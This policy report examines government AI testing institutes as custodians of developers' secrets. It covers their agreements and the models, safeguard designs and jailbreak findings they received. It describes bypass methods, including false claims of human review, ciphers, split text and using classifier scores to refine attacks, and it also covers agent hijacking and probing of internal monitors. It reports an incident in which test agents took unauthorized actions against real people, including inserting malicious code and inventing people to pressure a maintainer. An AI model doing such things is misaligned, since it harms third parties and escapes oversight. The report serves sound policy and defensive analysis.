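# Government AI safety institutes as holders of AI developers' confidential data

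## What are the institutes, and what secrets could they hold?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and studies the dangers they may pose. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Since 2024, leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have let the two institutes examine models before release and have given them confidential information about those models. These fairly small government offices therefore hold some valuable secrets. A leak could let competitors catch up with a company, or show a criminal how to get around a safety measure. The European Union has a comparable body, the EU AI Office, which can require developers to provide access and information that the other two institutes can only request.

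### Two institutes and a regulator

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that deals with measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration announced the institute, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It was mainly intended to evaluate the most advanced models (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023).

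On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported a day later. The present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from autumn 2026. It was in use by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the center deals only with machines cleverer than people.)

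The institute has stayed inside NIST through both renamings. The US Department of Commerce promised this in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) still placed it there in late October 2026. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also describes a recent request for the institute's officials to report informally to the White House.

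The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its parent department no longer exists. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, divided the department's functions among other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

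Neither of these bodies is a regulator, meaning an authority with legal power to compel companies to act and punish them if they refuse. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the British institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute also would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Lutnick took the same position on the American body, telling an awards ceremony in May 2025, "We're not going to regulate it." ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the remark from the trade paper Deadline. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A company that shares its secrets voluntarily can stop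 if it dislikes how the recipient treats them.

The EU AI Office is a regulator working under the EU AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology, where it investigates possible breaches and helps prepare decisions that the Commission then takes. Only the Office can enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks), according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

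Those provisions have applied to developers since August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since that day, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", through which the Office was already receiving information from developers in the year before it could compel them to provide any. The Commission counts more than 125 staff at the Office, but they are spread over six units, only one of which is the AI Safety unit.

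### The four duties of a custodian

A custodian is a body that holds another party's confidential information and has a duty to limit its use and disclosure. The role involves four duties, which go beyond keeping the information secret, and a body can meet three of them while breaching the fourth.

1. *Limit use.* The custodian may use the information only for the purpose for which the owner supplied it. Suppose an institute receives a model for a safety test, and a colleague down the corridor uses the results to decide which company should win a government contract. No secret has left the building, but the custodian has broken this duty.
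2. *Limit disclosure.* This concerns the people to whom the custodian knowingly shows the information: other agencies, contractors, allied governments, a court, a journalist who files a request for public records. A disclosure that the law forces on the custodian is still a disclosure.
3. *Keep the data secure.* Here the danger is people who never asked permission, such as a hacker or a spy on the staff. An institute could turn down every request for disclosure and still lose everything through one badly configured server.
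4. *Return or destroy the data* once the work is over. With paper, that meant sending back the box. With digital files it means finding every copy, including backups and working notes, and no procedure can reach what a tester remembers.

A statute, a contract or only a promise may bind an institute that holds confidential data. The duties can be worded the same way in all three cases, but the consequences of breaking them differ.

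The British government had this kind of role in mind from the beginning. The institute's founding paper noted that competition law and worries about intellectual property restrict what AI companies can tell one another, and suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between them. This is harder than just keeping secrets, because an intermediary has to pass something on (for example, that a certain trick defeats the safeguards of several leading models) without revealing whose models they are or how the safeguards work.

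### How far inside a tester can see

One reason for wanting access, according to the same UK government paper, was that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. How much an outside tester can verify depends on how much access the developer gives.

With *black-box access* the tester sees a model's outputs and nothing else, much as a customer does. Plenty can come of it. DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US institute, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and a test like that needs only the model's replies. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, FedScoop reported. They got about half the questions right, the best of them about two-thirds, and in most cases they went ahead and answered even when they had recognized a question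 as potentially dangerous. Replies alone do not reveal why. The model may have misjudged the danger, or a separate filter may have failed to trigger. (The questions are themselves a secret, incidentally. Scale has kept them back so that no model can have learned them in advance.)

*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as a description of the filters or of how the developer trained the model to refuse. The British founding paper describes plans for tests ranging from attacks on whole systems to close examination of individual safeguard components. Such examination is hard without being told how the components work.

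*White-box access* extends to the model's internals, above all its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that together make up the model. A tester with the weights can examine what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, or check whether a little retraining brings out a dangerous ability. The EU AI Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This goes well beyond access to outputs, though source code is not the same as the weights.

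The level of access is a fair guide to what a tester can find out, but not to how much harm a leak would do. A tester can study weights on the developer's own machines without taking a copy, whereas a copy on a government server puts the whole model at risk. Even black-box access can be dangerous if the developer has removed the model's safeguards, because the model may then explain things that the public version would refuse to discuss.

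### Who gains from a leak

Sensitive developer data is non-public information whose release would harm a developer or public safety. It is most usefully sorted by who would benefit from obtaining it.

Some of this information would mainly benefit competitors. For example, a description of a training method could include the data mixture, the order of the steps, and the settings that a company found only after many expensive runs had failed. A competitor who read it could avoid those failures. The developer would suffer a commercial loss, perhaps a huge one, but the public might not be harmed.

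Other data would help attackers, including the designs of safeguards, prompts that get past them, and security flaws that the developer has yet to fix. Detailed test results would also help them if the results show which step of making a weapon a model is good at helping with. Much of this data has little commercial value, and a leak would endanger people other than the developer and the custodian. Some of it goes out of date quickly, since a flaw is of little use to attackers once it is fixed, but knowledge about weapons does not.

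Other data would help a rival state. Model weights matter most, because a government with enough computers could run a stolen model without paying to train it, and could also remove its safeguards. Such a state would also want to know which research directions had worked and what the leading companies were using their computing power for.

These groups overlap. Model weights belong in all three, and a training method is worth stealing for both companies and states. The grouping still matters because a custodian that ranks secrets by commercial value would protect the training method well but give too little protection to a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

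### Evidence that stays inside the company

Information about *AI self-acceleration* fits this scheme awkwardly. The term means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. A model writes code for experiments, runs them, and perhaps suggests a more efficient way to train. The developer uses the improvement to build a stronger model, which does more of the next round of research. Whether each round goes faster than the last depends on how much the better model helps and how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Determining this requires measurements.

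The British government's 2023 founding paper for the AI Security Institute proposed evaluations that might track the use of AI to create more powerful systems, because this could bring "rapid advancements in a relatively short amount of time". The institute now studies how well AI systems can conduct AI research by themselves.

A test of that sort measures what a model can do, but not what the developer is doing with it. An institute might establish that a model completes a research task that would take a skilled person a day, and still not know whether the company is running ten copies or a hundred thousand, or whether its research has sped up as a result. The evidence on those questions consists of code records, computing budgets and the results of unpublished experiments, all held by the company. Public releases are a poor substitute, because a developer may use a model internally for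 months before selling it, or never sell it. *Acceleration data* are internal figures of this kind, covering how much of a developer's research AI does, how fast its algorithms are improving, and how much computing power it gives to automated research.

### An invented packet

To see what an institute would be taking on, it helps to have a definite bundle of secrets in view. The one below is invented. No developer has handed it over, and the figures in it describe no real company. Imagine that a leading developer sends a government institute:

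- (a) access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed;
- (b) a written description of a training method;
- (c) a quarterly table with three figures: AI wrote 90% of the company's research code, algorithmic gains came 1.8 times as fast as a year before, and 35% of the company's computing power went to automated research.

The model in (a) would be most useful to an attacker. If it never leaves the developer's computers, it is also the easiest of the three to take back, because the developer can switch off access. The description in (b) would appeal to competitors and rival states, and it cannot be taken back once somebody has understood it.

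The table's figures are easy to misread. AI could write 90% of the code and still do less than 90% of the research. If coding used to take up 40% of the time on a project, even instantaneous coding would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would remain. The figure for algorithmic gains measures acceleration more directly. Suppose that a year ago the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving every twelve months. At 1.8 times that pace, it halves in under seven months, and after a full year the same performance takes about 29% of the original computing power instead of 50%. This would not prove that AI caused the speedup, since the company might also have hired more researchers or bought more chips. A developer needs computing power to serve its customers and train its next model, so one that gives 35% of it to automated research presumably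 thinks the research is worth more.

A competitor could learn from those three numbers how far behind it was, an investor could trade on them, and a rival state could take them as a reason to hurry, although nobody could use them to build a weapon or copy a model. They are also very easy to leak, because an official could repeat them in one sentence. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, which takes time to copy and may set off an alarm when someone moves it out. The government holding the numbers would also have its own interest in them. A ministry that knew how fast its country's leading developer was speeding up would have strong reasons to use the figures in trade policy or military planning, even if the developer had sent them for another purpose.

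## What did the 2024 testing agreements promise, and what replaced them?

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic. An MOU is a written statement of intended cooperation and usually creates no legally enforceable duties. Nearly everything the public knows about these two comes from a short NIST press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

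According to the release, the institute would get access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's abilities and dangers, and how to reduce those dangers. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

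NIST did not define "major", say how many days before a launch access would begin, or indicate whether testers would see anything beyond a model's outputs. The release does not mention confidentiality.

### What the press added

SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) overstated the access, saying the companies would offer early access to "anything they create", which would include every abandoned experiment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, understated it. In a post that SC Magazine quoted, he called the deal "pre-release testing of our future models", leaving out the access after release and the joint research. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* was more careful. It compared the MOUs with the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had already made, and found that the MOUs went further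 because they let the government examine the models.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the MOUs as "non-legally binding agreements". MOUs are normally non-binding, but NIST did not use that phrase, and outsiders cannot check the terms. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted three weeks after the announcement that the full agreement was not public, and neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published any of the text since.

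The missing text matters because a document's title does not settle its legal force. Courts in the United States and England ask whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the wording is definite enough to enforce. Lawyers often draft an MOU so that only one or two paragraphs are binding, and confidentiality is often one of them. The parties may also sign a separate nondisclosure agreement, or a federal laboratory may use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which has confidentiality rules set by statute.

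Jackson is probably right about the promise to hand over models. If OpenAI stopped doing so, the institute would have little to sue over. Jackson's view is much less certain to hold for secrecy. If an official showed OpenAI's safeguard designs to a competitor, government secrecy laws would apply regardless of the MOU, but OpenAI could also sue for breach of contract only if a paragraph that outsiders have never seen allowed it.

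### If the institute advises against release

Suppose government testers find, ten days before a launch, that a model gives real help with one step in making a pathogen. They advise the company to delay the launch. The company's safety team thinks the test exaggerates the danger, and the marketing department has already booked advertising for the planned date.

Haven raised this problem in September 2024. NIST had not announced any consequence for a company that disregarded the results, or defined which findings would call for action. As far as outsiders can tell, the company in the example could launch without breaking its agreement. The testers could keep arguing, or warn colleagues elsewhere in government. It is unclear whether they could warn the public, because nobody has disclosed who decides what the institute may publish.

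The practical side was awkward too. Haven quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Companies would have to fit the tests into their development schedules. Haven also saw a trade-off in how much the two sides talked during a test: simply submitting a model would disrupt the company less, while continuing discussion would produce a more thorough assessment and cost both sides more. (Timing presumably affects the advice as well. A warning that arrives in the last week asks a company to cancel a launch, whereas one that arrives two months earlier may only ask it to fix something.)

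The government may be able to block a model's release even though the MOUs give it no veto. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). No public evidence connects that decision to the institute's testing. Still, a company deciding how frank to be during voluntary testing has to consider that the findings may reach officials with compulsory powers.

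### The renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The cooperation continued after the change of administration. NIST (2025) reported in September that the institute, by then called CAISI, had again partnered with the UK institute, working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems. Both companies published accounts of the improvements they made as a result.

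On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials also said they had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Updated memoranda of understanding therefore replaced the 2024 ones. Officials did not say when they renegotiated them or which paragraphs they changed.

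According to the 2024 press release, the agreements were meant to evaluate and reduce safety risks. According to the 2026 release, the new agreements were also meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". The same test results can serve both purposes. A model's score on a hacking test is evidence of danger, and officials can also compare it with a Chinese model's score to judge who is ahead. For a custodian with a duty to limit how data is used, this is a considerable expansion, because information that a company supplied to make its model safer may now inform trade or defense policy.

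Evaluators from across government may now take part in the tests. Experts from several agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes on AI and national security. NIST did not list the agencies involved or mention any limit on what information visiting evaluators could take back to their own agencies. The UK institute was the only outside body named in the 2024 announcement, and the 2026 announcement does not mention it.

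The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, and developers often give testers models with weakened or absent safeguards. A classified facility should make theft harder, since staff need security clearance and the computers are usually cut off from public networks. But a developer might not learn everything the testers found about its model if the results are classified and its engineers lack clearance.

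NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count began when OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The total may also include assessments after release and "other research", both of which the announcement had just mentioned, so it shouldn't be read as 40 models tested before launch. The evaluations of unreleased models matter more for custody, because a government office had examined systems the public had never seen and may still hold notes on them.

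According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier developer was now taking part in voluntary testing before release. NIST did not claim that all of them were, and Meta was not among the five companies.

### Britain's access by goodwill

The UK institute had access to models before the US institute did. Leading developers pledged in 2023 to let it test their models, and Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had allowed any testing beforehand. FedScoop reported that the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute. Anthropic signed its MOU with the US institute two months later.

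Less is known about the British terms than the American ones. The AI Security Institute announces a new research MOU with Google DeepMind on its website, but a research agreement doesn't necessarily cover access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give the institute the power to demand access.

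In September 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Politico reported on 24 September, in a story Stan summarized the next day, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said American systems had to be secure before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

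The administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It must have lasted at least a month for Anthropic, since Jones's article on Mythos 5.1 appeared on 9 September.

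### Which custody terms are known?

An agreement to hold another party's confidential data should specify how the custodian may use the data, with whom it may share it, and how long it may keep it. It should also specify who decides on publication, how soon the custodian must report a leak, and what happens when either side leaves the agreement.

| Term | US institute, 2024 | US institute, since May 2026 | UK institute |
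|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Partly known: evaluation, joint research, safety feedback | Partly known: now also informing government about capabilities and international competition | Partly known: safety testing and research |
| Onward sharing | Partly known: UK institute involved in feedback | Partly known: evaluators from other agencies may take part | Partly known: gave US institute its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
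| Retention | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication rights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Breach notice | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exit | Partly known: taking part is voluntary | Partly known: taking part is voluntary | Partly known: Anthropic withheld a model in 2026 |

None of the items in the table is fully known. A list of permitted uses limits a custodian only if other uses are forbidden, and no official has published such a prohibition. A developer can evidently stop sending models, but whether it can then demand its old material back is unknown. The lack of information on breach notice may be the most troubling gap. A company that hears about a leak the same day can change a filter before many people exploit the flaw, but after three months it can do little more than identify who exploited it.

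The terms may count for little in practice, since officials above the institute could stop publication whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed with it. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told the US institute to pause its public reports on models. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office asked companies three months later to hold models back from Britain.

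Some of the missing terms may be in the voluntary framework for Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Under the order, participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, and the framework sets out the details. People expected it to contain rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but the White House planned to show it only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

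### Are loose terms a weakness?

There is a good case for keeping such agreements voluntary. The two institutes were testing unreleased models in 2024, when no law required companies to cooperate. By the time the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit British testers with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

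Voluntary terms may also make companies more open. A developer that faces fines has reason to send what its lawyers say it must and nothing more. When Altman welcomed the 2024 deal, he wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". Jackson took this as a dig at SB 1047, a California bill that would have brought penalties and that the state legislature had just passed. It is hard to imagine many companies volunteering a model with its safeguards removed to an agency that could fine them for what it then did. (This is a guess about motives, of course, and the companies also had an obvious interest in avoiding the California bill.)

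NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements loosely because AI is progressing quickly. That is a reason to leave the choice of tests open, since a list written into a 2024 contract would have been out of date within months. But a rule that the institute must delete a company's files after 90 days, or report a leak within 24 hours, does not need rewriting each time a better model comes out.

The secrecy of the agreements is their hardest feature to defend. An agreement might contain details that would help an attacker, such as where the testing takes place, but officials could black those out. A developer may also reasonably fear that any concession it makes to one government will become the starting point for negotiations with the next, now that about a dozen countries have such institutes. Neither concern justifies withholding from the public how long an office keeps the material, and publishing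 an agreement would not prevent a company from leaving it.

The freedom to leave an agreement is supposed to deter the institute from misusing a developer's data, but leaving protects only data the developer has not yet sent. The developer also will not know it should leave unless somebody tells it about a misuse. Developers can also leave when testing matters most. For example, a company that sent in acceleration data every quarter could stop in the quarter when the figures jumped.

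Voluntary arrangements are also weak because a third party can interrupt them, as the events of September 2026 showed. Neither Anthropic nor the UK institute had announced a dispute with the other. The White House made a request, Anthropic apparently complied, and the British had no law and no known contract to invoke. A binding agreement would at least have given them grounds to object, although a company caught between its own government and a foreign testing body would probably still have obeyed its own government.

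People outside the process have few ways to check any of this. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, complained that the hidden American framework would conceal both the criteria for evaluations and the reasoning behind their outcomes. In Britain, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the director of the country's AI institute on 7 September that a meeting it had requested in July had been confirmed only that week. The delay is minor, but it matters because Parliament is best placed to ask about the terms on the public's behalf.

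The US government has shown little sign of wanting firmer promises. At the end of September, six large companies signed new safety commitments at the White House, which were described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Only the signatories know whether the MOU updated in 2026 covers material that a developer supplied under the old one. Since the old agreement, the US institute has taken on the job of informing the government about international competition, and evaluators from other agencies have joined its work. If a developer gave the institute a description of its safeguards in late 2024 for a safety test, whether those evaluators may now open it depends on whether the updated MOU covers it.

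## What have developers actually handed over?

In the joint tests that the two institutes published in 2024, they had temporary use of an unreleased model and, as far as outsiders can tell, little else. No published account shows a developer describing its safeguards to either institute that year. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were supplying models with the safeguards removed and details of how those safeguards worked. Neither the companies nor the institutes have reported a transfer of model weights, training methods or acceleration data.

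### Two tests in late 2024

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. (The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials.) The institutes had a "limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), but their technical report does not give the number of days. NIST had announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, so the American testers probably had less than eight weeks.

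The access was apparently black-box. The testers' software sent the model a written task and a list of tools, and the model sent back some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a computer command. The software ran the command on a virtual machine and returned the result, and the model then proposed another action. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

The British institute set Claude 47 hacking challenges, most of which required finding a string of text hidden on a target system. With ten attempts at each, Claude solved 90% of those at the level of a technical non-expert and 36% of those at the level of a professional with one to three years' experience. The American institute gave it nine tasks in improving machine-learning programs. Claude averaged 57% on a scale from 0% for a simple starting program to 100% for the best human result. This was not a statistically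 significant improvement on the previous version.

The safeguards did badly against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The UK institute reused, without changes, one it had developed against the previous version of Claude. The new version complied with 78% of the harmful requests from a public test set on a single try, and with 98% of them at least once in five tries.

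The UK and American institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published the report four weeks after it. They used labels such as "Known Attack #1" to conceal which jailbreaks they were describing. The UK institute also withheld its biology results, while the American one published scores from a public set of multiple-choice questions.

The test of OpenAI's o1 that December was similar, but the institutes received a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which did not specify which were missing. The unfinished model also made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to write software to recover from them. With ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. It did no better than its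 predecessors on the machine-learning tasks. The UK institute again withheld its biology results, and this time neither institute reported a test of the safeguards.

Hacking specialists from two other agencies were already reading transcripts of o1's test attempts alongside the US institute's own experts. They came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, and the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence.

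### The safeguard tests of 2025

In May 2025 the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by attacking them. The work continued through July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user, and August, when it released GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

This was extensive grey-box access. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain guardrails. The testers could also read the reasoning of its monitors, which are separate AI models that check for dangerous use. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others one at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

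The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described settings that let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI made a range of fixes. By the end, the UK institute judged that a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and that developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban a real attacker before the attack was ready.

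OpenAI's account of its work with the US institute is narrower, and does not mention giving it helpful-only models or the monitors' reasoning. The American team received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Combined with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the flaws let the team remotely control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

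Anthropic worked with both institutes for about a year, but its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) does not separate what each received. The institutes' testers examined several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. It also gave them details of its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests.

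The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a prompt got through. Someone who can see the scores also learns whether each change brought a blocked prompt closer to getting through, and can use that to improve an attack step by step.

Some of the flaws were simple. A false statement that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the early classifiers. Other attacks used ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard architecture instead of only blocking that attack.

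The public learned about this work mainly from the companies' posts, since the notice from CAISI (2025) only directed readers to them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* was also brief, but in it the institute acknowledged receiving non-public tools and safeguard details from both developers. This supports the companies' accounts in general, though not every item on their lists. Nobody published the jailbreaks or success rates like those in the 2024 reports.

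### What the tests of 2026 reveal

The two institutes apparently needed no secrets from the model's developer for the joint test they published on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had been public since 16 July, so the institutes had about a week to test it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

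In this test, the institutes had privileged access to the American models used for comparison. They ran these models with system-level safeguards disabled, which the public versions do not allow. Without that access, refusals would have lowered the American scores and made the comparison between countries' models less direct.

Since the start of 2025, NIST has listed assessments only of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Yet by May 2026 it had counted more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The public therefore has less detail about the US institute's tests of American models than it had in 2024.

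The UK's AI Security Institute has published more. It has described tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and, in spring 2026, tests of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In July the institute reported early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. This gave its testers a closer view of what happens inside a company than testing a product does, though they can't tell from a monitor's weaknesses how much of the company's research is done by AI.

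The institute published its September post on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model, so the post does not show that the institute had access before the release.

### Why testers want the safeguards off

When a model with safeguards fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the tester cannot be sure whether it lacked the ability or refused to help. The difference matters because people keep finding jailbreaks, and the next one may give criminals access to whatever the model can do. Testing the model without its safeguards gives a better estimate of that worst case.

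Access to a model without its safeguards also makes it easier to find weaknesses in those safeguards. Suppose a filter on incoming requests misses 5% of attacks, the model answers 10% of those that reach it, and a filter on replies misses 5% of the harmful answers. If these failures are independent, about one attack in 4,000 gets through, and a tester who sends 1,000 will probably see none succeed. With both filters off, about 100 of the 1,000 succeed, and the tester can study what they have in common. Real failures are not independent, since a cipher that gets past one filter may well get past the other. Anthropic's testers worked in a similar way, developing attacks against unprotected models and then refining them against stronger and stronger defenses.

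Anyone who stole this access would have the same advantages. OpenAI's 2025 tests found that a real attacker would set off many warnings and probably lose the account. A thief using a tester's login might not be banned, because OpenAI had disabled bans for the testers. The company could still cut off the login once it noticed the theft, but it could not cut off access to stolen weights.

Sharing models with institutes has become riskier as the models have become more capable. Given the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). During one evaluation, it found and used two such flaws. OpenAI limits access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, or saved copies, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).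 An institute that received an unrestricted version would hold a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous for most of its customers.

A model without its usual safeguards can be dangerous even if nobody steals it. In July 2026 the UK institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

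The missing classifiers only partly explain this. The agents had open internet access, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. The institute also had no system monitoring the runs in real time.

### Records that the institutes create

Testing also produces sensitive material, including transcripts. The US institute ran 40 hacking challenges on o1 ten times each, with up to 100 messages per attempt, so this one set of tests could generate as many as 40,000 messages. A transcript of a successful attack contains the commands that made it work. If a model without safeguards has given a good answer to a question about making a pathogen, a thief could get that answer from the transcript without access to the model.

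Successful jailbreaks may be worth more to an attacker than the documents that helped testers find them, since someone has already done the difficult part. They can also outlast the model for which the testers wrote them. The UK institute's attack on the June 2024 version of Claude still worked on the October version, and the US institute borrowed it for its own tests. Returning Anthropic's files would not have removed that danger. (Whether the memoranda even treat an attack written by the institute as the developer's confidential information is unknown.)

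Anthropic also reported that government testers had built automated systems that gradually turn a weak jailbreak into a strong one. Anyone who obtained such a system could try to make new jailbreaks even after the company had patched the existing ones.

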